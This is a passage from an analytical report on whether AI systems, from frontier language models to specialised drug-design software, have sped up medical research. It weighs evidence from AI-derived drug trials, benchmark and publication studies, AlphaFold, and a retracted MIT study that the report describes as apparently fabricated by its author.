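Google has since connected Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports tests in materials science, biology and computing. In one, the system planned a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials, and a partly automated reactor produced a material with a similar layered structure. The drug company Daiichi Sankyo has had early access to Co-Scientist, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), so results from a drug programme may follow.

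OpenAI describes how Sid Sijbrandij's team used ChatGPT to write code and research possible therapies after his rare bone cancer returned with no standard treatments left. The team then founded a company, Valius, to do the same for others. In eight months Valius analysed 15 clients' tumours and found a treatment lead for every client, meaning a therapy that a doctor could plausibly try. For one client with a brain tumour, standard DNA testing had found no leads, but Valius found high levels of DLL3, a surface protein that some newer drugs target. A plausible therapy is a low bar, and finding one for every client doesn't mean that any of them lived longer.

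### Was the answer already known?

The Imperial case seems to be the clearest test of originality because the answer had not been published, although part of the mechanism had. In 2023, some of the same researchers published evidence that this family of mobile DNA spreads by taking phage tails. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the tails come from many kinds of phage, which is a much smaller step than working out the whole mechanism.

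Robin's first hit, Y-27632, had a similar origin. Ghareeb and colleagues traced it to a single paper, which had already shown that it helps human eye cells of this type engulf more material. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme and was already used in the eye. Co-Scientist rated its own KIRA6 idea as only moderately new because others had studied the same target in leukaemia.

Connecting known facts can still be valuable. Ghareeb and colleagues list drugs whose second use emerged years after the key insight was published. For ketamine, the delay was 22 years. If models find many more such cases, Koller was too pessimistic about how many treatments can be found in existing knowledge. None of the model-proposed drugs described in this section has yet become a treatment for its proposed use.

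Researchers can test for originality with a time split. They use a model whose training data ends before a chosen date, block its access to anything later, and ask it to predict what scientists went on to find. Mitchener and colleagues did a version of this after a Kosmos run reproduced a preprint about the wiring of nerve cells that its language models might have seen in training. They repeated the run with models whose training ended before the preprint appeared, and Kosmos got the same two main results.

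Such a test can leak the answer in several ways. A company may add newer text in a late round of training without changing the cutoff date it announces, and a search tool may return an old web page that someone has since updated. Scientists also discuss findings at conferences long before they publish them. The hardest leak to prevent comes from the question itself, because someone who knows the answer usually picks the data and the wording. In the nerve-cell run, Kosmos received exactly the measurements that the human team had found informative, so it did not have to decide what to measure.

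A time split also needs a baseline to compare the model with. A simple program that ranked proteins by how many recent papers linked them to a disease would predict some future targets too, because researchers tend to study what others are already studying. The test also has to count wrong predictions, because a system that lists 30 hypotheses has 30 chances to match a later discovery.

### Answering questions and completing research

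Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,125 questions based on real research projects for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. The best models of 2025 correctly answered 71% of the biology questions and 60% of the chemistry questions. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions that are not based on specific research projects.

A model that gets each answer right 71% of the time would finish only 18% of projects that need five correct answers in a row without a mistake. In practice, a researcher can notice an error and go back. Song and colleagues also had models run whole projects, in which the models proposed a hypothesis, tested it by simulation or experiment, and revised it. The best model varied from project to project, and some models did well on a project despite scoring badly on the questions related to it. Song and colleagues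 attributed this to guided exploration and luck.

The leading models also made many of the same mistakes, even though different companies built them. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a reviewer who makes different mistakes, which matters for Robin because it uses Claude to judge ideas from an OpenAI model.

These scores are already old. GPT-5 got only 23% on working out molecules' structures from one kind of instrument data, but in 2026 Claude Opus 5 correctly handled data of that general kind for a routine sample. Shaywitz quotes a rule from the medical researchers Azad, Krumholz and Saria that would make any score more useful, "study form = use form". Under this rule, people should test a tool with the users, information and constraints it will have in real work. For target selection, that would mean giving a drug company's team the model's advice before the team decides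 which projects to fund.

### What a result in cells can show

The sceptics claim that nobody can tell which hypotheses hold in patients, not that medicine is short of them. Binimetinib is a good example. It was the most potent of the leukaemia drugs in the dish, but it had already produced disappointing results in a trial. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a system can carry out a protocol and measure correctly while still investigating the wrong question.

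Suppose that one proposed mechanism in 20 is right, that a drug for a right mechanism passes a cell test 80% of the time, and that a drug for a wrong one passes 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a mechanism is right after its drug passes is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 9.5%.

The cell test has nearly doubled the chance that the idea is right, but the idea is still probably wrong. A stricter test that only 5% of wrong ideas passed would raise that chance to 46%.

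Better proposals would also help. If one in five of the mechanisms an AI proposed were right, a mechanism that passed the original test would have a 33% chance of being right. Proposing better mechanisms is the most direct way for a general model to overcome the lack of disease knowledge, but nobody has measured whether any model does this. The published cases can't show it because they stop at the cell test, so they are only slight evidence against the sceptics' view.

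The heart-scarring run is more relevant to the dispute because its evidence comes from data on people's genes and health, and drugs supported by human genetic evidence have tended to succeed more often. However, people chose the data and the method for the run.

Many of these proposals involve drugs that doctors already use, so a trial could start without years of chemistry and animal tests. But Phase II trials of all 30 drugs on Robin's first list would still cost $1.2 billion, at the $40 million per drug in the worked example of a typical company. Someone has to choose which few to try, and so far the systems rank the drugs by having another model pick the more convincing argument.

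Drug targets chosen with other kinds of AI have gone further in testing than those chosen with general models. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes how researchers combined text mining with other data to pick the protein TNIK as a target, and a drug against it has reached Phase II trials.

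## How drugs made with AI have fared in patients

The drug against TNIK, now called rentosertib, is one of more than a hundred AI-derived drugs that companies have tested in people. The developers used software to choose the target for some of these drugs, to help design the molecule for others, and to do both for a few. In the best-known cases, the software was not a general model like Claude or ChatGPT.

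### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues, consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published the first count of how such drugs do in trials, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They went through the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. By December 2023, 24 of them had completed Phase I, and the team judged 21 successful. Ten had completed Phase II, four of them successfully.

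With only ten drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the Phase II success rate is wide, from about 17% to 69%, so AI-derived drugs might do much worse than others at this stage or twice as well. The Phase I interval, 69% to 96%, is above the industry's historical range of 40–65%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, because at a true rate of 65%, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about once in 75 tries.

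Jayatunga and colleagues described the 40% success rate in Phase II as comparable to historical averages. The data company PitchBook compared it with a current industry average of 29% and treated it as an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Ten drugs are too few to show which reading is right. If the true rate were 28%, the figure Chancellor calculated for the whole industry, four or more of ten drugs would still succeed about 30% of the time.

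The comparison also depends on what counts as a success. The team looked at drugs that had completed a phase and judged how the trials went, whereas Chancellor's figures count whether a drug moved on to the next phase. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that entered trials in January 2020, is often called the first AI-designed drug tested in people. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, describes its safety in Phase I as favourable, but its developer dropped it. It would therefore be a success in a count of safe trials but a failure in a count of drugs that moved on.

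*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains that the 75 drugs included new molecules, antibodies and vaccines, but also older drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. These repurposed drugs made up most of the AI pipeline before 2020, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, so they were probably well represented among the drugs that had finished a trial by 2023. Repurposed drugs have usually passed safety tests in people already, so it would be surprising if many failed when tested for safety again.

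*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises a related objection from Bender and colleagues, that most AI-derived programmes work on established biology with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less common anyway. A fair comparison would need drugs developed without AI for equally familiar targets.

Still, the pattern is roughly what Koller would predict. If AI has improved molecules but not ideas about disease, drugs made with it should do better than average in Phase I, which mainly tests the molecule, and about average in Phase II.

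### Counts since 2024

The research firm IQVIA has since compared AI-enabled drugs with other drugs from companies of the same size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for other programmes at similar companies. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare.

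Roland argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, and they don't. This is a good argument, and it makes the Phase I advantage more valuable than it first looks. In the worked example of a typical company, raising the Phase I success rate from 52% to 75% while later rates stayed the same would save about $190 million per approval, half as much as the Phase II improvement would save.

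Roland also calls the group of AI-enabled drugs relatively small and notes that industry-wide success rates didn't change. In most of these programmes, AI designed a molecule for a known target. The advantage could therefore come from safer targets as well as better molecules, unless the comparison drugs had equally well-known targets.

The widest recent count of AI-enabled drugs in human trials is Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues' *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a conference abstract published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Its main figures are reported in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by an AI consultancy. By December 2025, 63 companies had put 117 of these drugs into human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II.

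The eight drugs that had got that far were 6.8% of the 117. That is almost the same as the industry's overall approval rate, but it is not a success rate, because many of the other drugs were still in earlier trials. Jayatunga and colleagues had already found ten drugs with completed Phase II trials two years earlier, so the two teams must have used different definitions. Other trackers list more than 173 AI-designed programmes in trials. No official register records which drugs used AI, so each count depends on what its compilers accept as AI.

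According to the abstract, the typical company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase I trial. AI companies often advertise much shorter times for single drugs, but those times leave out the years spent building the software and the laboratory.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most interesting of these drugs for the dispute about targets, because both its target and its molecule came from software. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for no known reason and patients slowly lose the ability to breathe. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, found the target, an enzyme called TNIK, by using AI to analyse genetic and other molecular data from patients' tissue. Researchers had studied TNIK for years, but a lead investigator says nobody had connected it with fibrosis.

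Insilico then designed the molecule with a generative adversarial network, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. In this method, one neural network proposes molecules and another tries to tell them apart from real ones, which trains the first to make more realistic proposals. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, steered the proposals towards useful properties. Going from target to candidate took about 18 months, and the drug entered Phase I in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

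Rentosertib became famous through a Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II. *AI Meets IPF* reports that no earlier trial had tested an AI-designed drug against a target that AI had also identified. Doctors in China gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. They mainly checked safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those taking the placebo.

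Each group had only about 18 people. The 95% confidence interval for the 60-milligram group's 98.4 millilitre gain ran from 10.9 to 185.9. If the placebo group varied about as much, the interval for the difference between the two runs from roughly zero to 240 millilitres, so the drug might help a great deal or hardly at all. The 60-milligram group also did best of the three, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it is. However, the benefit increased with the dose, as would be expected if the drug works.

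Rentosertib's safety was less clear than headlines suggested. Seven patients stopped taking it because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the same disease. Of the patients on 60 milligrams a day, 67% completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. When that many people leave a small group, the group's average result can change depending on who stays.

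Insilico skipped Phase IIb, the larger trial that usually comes next, and moved to Phase III in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company announced the trial in July (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial*, 2026), and the first patient received the drug in September, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. About 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks.

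The trial should be large enough to show whether the drug works. If half the patients take the drug and patients vary as much as they did in the small Phase IIa trial, it can reliably detect a difference of about 60 millilitres, half of what Phase IIa found. Patients will probably vary more over a year, which would make the threshold somewhat higher. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

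By then rentosertib will have spent eight years in human trials, after a discovery stage of a year and a half. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, says the company can now go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he said in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the label

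Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes red, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that immune cells use to pass on signals. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus for $4 billion.

Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two Phase III trials in plaque psoriasis. One trial enrolled 1,108 people, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 study of oral zasocitinib in plaque psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Zasocitinib also did better than apremilast. The most common side effects were colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne, as AJMC (2025) reported. The FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review in September 2026 and should decide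 in the first quarter of 2027.

A few dozen patients would have been enough to show that the difference between 70% and 12% wasn't due to chance. Takeda enrolled far more, presumably because it also had to show that the drug was better than apremilast and look for uncommon side effects. This counts somewhat against Amodei's hope that very effective drugs will need only small, quick trials, at least for diseases like psoriasis that aren't fatal and can already be treated.

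Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020 by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulation combined with machine learning. Chemists used physics-based simulation long before the present AI boom. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI-discovered drug, but Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

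The software didn't choose the target either. Bristol Myers Squibb's psoriasis drug Sotyktu blocks the same protein and won approval in September 2022 (BioSpace, *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*). Takeda has since tested the two drugs against each other, and zasocitinib did better (BioWorld). So zasocitinib is good evidence that computation can help chemists make a better molecule for a target already known to work. That is valuable to people with psoriasis, but it is little evidence on whether AI can find new targets, which Koller thinks matters most.

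GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, is a similar case. It blocks TSLP, a protein that helps start inflammation in the airways. Doctors already treat severe asthma with tezepelumab, an antibody that targets the same protein and is given by injection every four weeks. Generate Biomedicines, which makes GB-0895, says it used AI to make its antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body.

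In a Phase I trial with 96 people, half of the antibody was still in the body after about 89 days. At that rate, roughly a quarter is left after six months, when Generate plans to give the next injection. It is testing this schedule in two Phase III trials with about 1,600 people in total. The first trial began in December 2025. The main results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029. Two injections a year would be a real convenience if the drug works as well as one that needs thirteen. However, Generate took the biological idea from earlier research.

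There is no agreed rule for how much AI a drug needs before it counts as AI-discovered. Companies have more reason to use the label when raising money from investors who like AI than after a drug fails. When Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181, the head of Exscientia, the AI company that had designed it, said the company had been responsible only for the design and that Sumitomo had made the clinical decisions. That may well be true, but if so, a successful trial wouldn't have been Exscientia's achievement alone.

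### Drugs that failed

REC-994 came from Recursion, a company that uses software to look for drugs in microscope images of cells. It was intended to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of weak blood vessels in the brain can bleed. In the mid-2010s, software compared images of diseased cells treated with known compounds, and REC-994 was among those that made the cells look healthier.

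In REC-994's Phase II trial, the malformations shrank in 50% of the patients on the high dose and in 28% of those on the placebo. That looked encouraging, but Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, along with two others. *AI in Drug Discovery* cites limited efficacy as the problem. REC-994's history is a reason not to treat rentosertib's small trial as proof.

Verge Genomics used AI to choose a target for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Its drug, VRG50635, was supposed to help nerve cells clear out waste. The company expected this to lower the blood level of neurofilament light, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, but the level rose in an early-stage trial. The drug never got past that stage. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks. Verge has since moved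 away from developing its own drugs.

BenevolentAI developed BEN-2293 to treat eczema. The company found the drug's target with a knowledge graph, a database that links genes, diseases and drugs based on published research. The drug was safe in a 28-day trial with 91 adults, but it did not meet the trial's goals for itch and inflammation. BenevolentAI then announced plans to lay off up to 180 people.

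Most drugs fail, so how these three failed is more informative than the fact that they did. In each case, AI had chosen the target or matched the compound to the disease, and the drug then didn't help patients enough. Zasocitinib, which did help, acts on a target that researchers already knew. These cases suggest, but can't show, that AI has been better at designing molecules than at choosing targets, because they are a few famous examples and not a random sample. Rentosertib is the best candidate so far for an important exception.

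Molecules designed by computer can also prove unsafe. Schrödinger, a company known for physics-based simulation, stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after it caused two deaths in a Phase I trial.

Some other early results look better. Recursion's REC-4881 is for an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps, many of which would eventually turn into cancer. In 12 patients, the polyps had shrunk by a median of 43% after 13 weeks. Iambic's cancer drug IAM1363 shrank tumours in about five of 18 patients, many of whom had already tried several treatments. Neither trial had a control group, so the results give little evidence of how the drugs compare with existing care.

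### The melanoma vaccine

On 19 August 2026, Merck and Moderna announced that intismeran autogene, a cancer vaccine made separately for each patient, had succeeded in Phase III. Gioino (2026) reported that Moderna's share price more than doubled that day. Some enthusiasts credited the vaccine to AI.

The vaccine is for patients who have had surgery to remove melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A laboratory reads the tumour's DNA to find mutations that the patient's healthy cells don't have. Software then picks up to 34 mutations, favouring those the patient's immune system is most likely to recognise. The company makes a strand of mRNA with instructions for the matching protein fragments. After the injection, the patient's cells produce the fragments, and immune cells learn to attack any remaining cancer cells that carry them.

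The trial randomly assigned 1,137 patients to one of two treatments. Two thirds got the vaccine plus pembrolizumab, an established drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, and the rest got pembrolizumab alone (AJMC's *Moderna, Merck mRNA Cancer Vaccine Succeeds in Late-Stage Trial* (2026)). Patients who got the vaccine went longer without the cancer coming back or spreading to distant parts of the body. The result was already clear at an interim analysis, before the trial's planned end, according to BioCentury's *Moderna, Merck Phase III win opens door to personalized neoantigen vaccines* (2026).

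The companies didn't say in August how large the benefit was (Practical Dermatology's *INTerpath-001* (2026)). The best available figure comes from a smaller Phase IIb trial with five years of follow-up, in which the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 49% (OncLive, 2026). The confidence interval is wide, from 11% to 71%, but even an 11% reduction would matter to patients at high risk. The August announcement was about recurrence and spread. Whether patients live longer is a separate question that takes more time to answer.

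This is a major advance in cancer treatment, and it uses machine learning to choose the vaccine's mutations. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the machine learning, because it compared the vaccine with no vaccine. To measure the software's contribution, researchers would have to give some patients a vaccine whose mutations were chosen by a simple rule, or even at random, and compare the results. The software's selection may make all the difference, or 34 mutations may be so many that almost any reasonable selection would include a few good ones.

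Much of the credit clearly belongs to advances other than AI. The vaccine needed cheap DNA sequencing, decades of research on tumour immunity, and a way to manufacture a different product for every patient. In *IR Insights*, Moderna's chief executive, Bancel (2026), called the result a milestone for "mRNA science".

### No approvals yet, and mostly old software

By 18 November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. In early 2020 BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022 after large trials. AI did not discover baricitinib, which doctors had already been prescribing for years, but Jayatunga and colleagues included repurposed drugs in their count, so by their definition AI may already have its first approval.

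The lack of approvals, which critics often cite against AI, is weaker evidence than it sounds because drugs take so long to test. DSP-1181 entered trials in January 2020, and the average drug takes 10.5 years from Phase I to approval, according to BIO. Even if AI-derived drugs succeeded twice as often as others, most of their approvals would come after 2030. For the same reason, nobody can yet measure their overall success rate. *AI in Drug Discovery* puts it at 8% to 12%, the same as for other drugs, but so few have completed Phase III that this can only be an estimate.

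The table shows how old most of the relevant AI work is.

| Drug | What the software did | Kind of software | When | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Neural networks trained on patient data and on molecules | In trials by 2021 | Small Phase IIa gain, Phase III under way |
| Zasocitinib | Helped design the molecule | Physics-based simulation with machine learning | Identified in 2020 | Passed Phase III |
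| GB-0895 | Improved the antibody | Specialised protein models | From about 2021 | Phase III under way |
| REC-994 | Matched a known compound to a disease | Image analysis | Mid-2010s | Dropped after Phase II |
| VRG50635 | Chose the target | Analysis of human tissue data | In trials by 2022 | Failed in an early trial |
| BEN-2293 | Chose the target | Knowledge graph | Before 2023 | Failed in Phase IIa |
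| Melanoma vaccine | Picks mutations for each patient | Specialised prediction model | In trials by 2021 | Passed Phase III |

Work on all seven began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Successes such as the melanoma vaccine and failures such as BEN-2293 are therefore both weak evidence about whether frontier models will produce good drugs.

The record is still relevant because drugs made with newer software must pass the same trials, where drugs based on new ideas about disease have so far done worst. If frontier models choose targets better than a knowledge graph did in 2019, their drugs should eventually succeed more often in Phase II, but the success rate should stay about the same if the models only design molecules faster.

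DeepMind's offshoot Isomorphic Labs has some of the best specialised software and raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By the end of July it had not announced a drug in human trials. Hassabis, who runs it, first expected trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development, but it fits poorly with the prediction that AI will cut drug discovery to weeks.

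Rentosertib took about four years from the start of Phase I to published Phase IIa results. At that pace, a drug designed with help from a frontier model in 2026 that entered trials in 2027 would have published Phase IIa results in about 2031.

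## Whether medical research as a whole has sped up

Drugs designed with frontier models will take years to reach patients, but if medical research has sped up, that should show up sooner in measures such as the number of discoveries, new drug targets and drugs entering trials. So far, the clearest increase is in the number of papers that individual scientists write.

### More papers per scientist

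*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, or papers posted online before peer review, from 2018 to June 2024. About 221,000 came from bioRxiv, the largest archive for biology. To detect language model use, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then looked for the word patterns of those rewrites in later abstracts. They counted authors as adopters from their first flagged paper onwards, and compared adopters' output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

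After adoption, biologists posted 53% more preprints relative to the comparison group. On arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, the figure was 36%.

The increase was largest among researchers who probably found English hardest. On bioRxiv, it was 89% for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% to 46% depending on the archive. This suggests that AI mainly reduced the time spent writing. A laboratory can publish more papers from the same experiments if it writes up results it would previously have left unpublished. That is useful, but it isn't the acceleration Amodei has in mind.

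Some of the 53% may also come from the method. A scientist who posts eight papers in a year has more chances of being flagged than one who posts one, so an unusually busy year can look like a result of adopting AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that productivity may influence the date of adoption and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

The extra papers may also be weaker. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Editors can no longer treat polished writing as a rough sign of careful work, and they have more papers to read. But researchers who adopted AI cited more books and newer, less famous papers, which fits OpenAI's argument that language models help specialists find work they would otherwise miss.

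### What 2.5 million papers can show

If enough biologists write 50% more papers, the total should rise too. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, about half of them from the health and life sciences. They tracked vocabulary, range of topics, layout, references, team size and number of papers, and checked whether each trend changed after 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

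Most trends continued, but the wording of papers changed. Of 14,484 common words, 796, such as "underscore", became markedly more frequent, and 199, such as "good", became rarer. Health and life science papers also seemed to cover a narrower range of topics after 2022, mostly because journals printed the same standard statements about licences and authors' roles in every paper. The apparent narrowing largely disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases. References per paper grew faster in both fields, perhaps because researchers had started using AI to search the literature.

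The number of health and life science papers jumped in 2023, especially in Asia. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to recovery from a 2022 slump that COVID had probably caused. They may well be right, but the slump also makes a moderate effect of AI very hard to see. If a fifth of biologists had adopted language models and each wrote 53% more papers, the total would rise by about 11%, which the slump and recovery could easily hide. In computer science and physics, however, growth sped up after 2022, and the team links this to language models.

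The study's title claims more than its method can support. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how scientists write and how many papers they publish. A paper that identifies the cause of a disease may have the same vocabulary, layout and number of references as one that reports a dead end. The data also leave out research that drug companies don't publish. The study is therefore decent evidence that AI hasn't led to a large number of papers of a new kind in biology, but weak evidence about whether biologists are discovering more.

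### How many researchers use AI

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, used a language model to analyze the descriptions of 58,746 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded in 2025. AI of some kind was a substantial part of the method in 15.9% of them. Of these AI projects, 79% were still in research and development, and 14.7%, or about 2% of all the projects, involved deploying AI in clinics or other real settings.

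These figures cover one year, so they can't show whether use is growing. They include every kind of machine learning, but leave out biologists who use ChatGPT to fix code and don't mention it in their grant applications.

Evidence is mixed on how much life scientists use language models to write papers. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from one publisher for words that language models favour and found lower uptake in the life sciences than in engineering or the social sciences. Bekkerman and colleagues, however, found that vocabulary had shifted about as much in health and life science papers as in computer science papers.

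A more direct measure is OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT has 200,000 weekly life-science users, most of whom use it to work on the literature. But finding a paper in ten minutes instead of an hour speeds up a project only if reading was holding it up. An experiment that has to wait three weeks for cells to grow will still end on the same day. The count also includes people who would have found the paper with an ordinary search engine and people who lost time because of a wrong answer. To measure the benefit, OpenAI would have to compare these users' results with those of similar researchers who didn't have ChatGPT.

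### AlphaFold and the supply of protein structures

AlphaFold is a specialised model, so we can learn only a little about ChatGPT or Claude from its effects. But economists have an unusually good chance to look for an effect on discovery itself, because researchers got access to its predictions in July 2021 and laboratories have to deposit the structures they measure in the Protein Data Bank to publish them.

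Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted measured structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than comparable researchers. The comparison group was structural biologists with similar earlier careers whose work didn't draw on AlphaFold or any of the field's other leading advances. Researchers who had taken up other recent advances showed smaller increases, which makes it less likely that any fashionable method would have produced the same result.

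Matching on past careers misses some differences between researchers, such as a large grant that arrives the next year. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, cite work by the economist Yu showing that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they can't establish cause, and that they probably overestimate use because they infer it from citations. Google DeepMind (2025) states the result more strongly, writing that researchers using AlphaFold 2 "see an increase of over 40%". The Innovation Growth Lab ran the study with DeepMind's support.

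The same researchers published only 2.5% more papers, so anyone counting papers, as Bekkerman and colleagues did, would have missed nearly all of the change. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but researchers who used AlphaFold saw no clear increase in clinical citations to their work as a whole.

Hill and Stein counted structures in the whole archive instead of following AlphaFold's users. After removing duplicates and COVID proteins, they found that laboratories deposited structures at almost the same rate after July 2021 as before. Both results could be right. If the adopters had been producing a fifth of all structures and then produced 47% more, the total would have risen by about 9%, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. But the total would also have stayed flat if the most productive researchers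 had simply adopted AlphaFold first.

Laboratories did use AlphaFold. Researchers who work out protein structures with X-rays can save time by starting from a similar known structure or a predicted one. By early 2024, when they used a starting structure for a protein with no close measured relative, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

The predictions also seem to have changed what biologists study. Before AlphaFold, only about 8% of the half a million proteins in Hill and Stein's sample had a measured structure. The predictions added little for those proteins but were mostly new information for the rest. After the release, basic research on proteins without a measured structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and the gap reached 35% to 40% by 2024. In one case, researchers hypothesised from a predicted structure that a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, joins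 two others to recognise a protein on the egg, and then confirmed this in experiments.

Since this compares two groups of proteins, some of the rise may be attention that moved from one group to the other. That shift could still be valuable, because by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them.

Hill and Stein found no shift by 2024 in drug research towards proteins with newly predicted structures. They looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. Hill and Stein suspect that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project, because a company also needs to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Koller makes the same argument about mechanisms, and Hill and Stein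 add data on hundreds of thousands of proteins. Papers linking these proteins to disease have started to increase, so drug projects may follow in a few years.

### The study that MIT disavowed

All these studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, or compare proteins that differ in other ways. A company that gave AI to some of its scientists at random would provide much better evidence. In November 2024 a second-year doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) claimed to describe such a company in a paper posted online.

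Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, wrote that a large American company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials, randomizing which teams got it first. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, the bottom third gained little, and 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work. The paper suggested that the findings might also apply to drug discovery.

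Nobody else had numbers like these, and they spread quickly. A witness cited the paper to Congress in the month it appeared, and *Nature* covered it soon afterwards. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service among those that referred to it. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, called it "fantastic", and the labour economist David Autor was "floored", according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*

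In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to both economists with doubts. Dugan and Lahart report in a Wall Street Journal article, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, that Elkan thought the technology sounded too good for its supposed date and wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. Later that month the glass and materials company Corning filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, and a United Nations agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan thought might fit the description, both denied running the experiment or sharing any data. Earlier drafts also put the scientists in different numbers of teams, 421 in April 2024 and 221 in September.

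On 16 May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and the archive that hosted it has since removed it, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and only the agreement to use them was fake. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study.

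The 44% figure therefore deserves no weight. Discarding it removes what had looked like randomised evidence from a working research laboratory, but doesn't show that AI fails to help scientists. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke publicly because the paper was already influencing discussions and projections of AI's effect on science. Forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 may still rely on it.

### Approvals, new targets and trial starts

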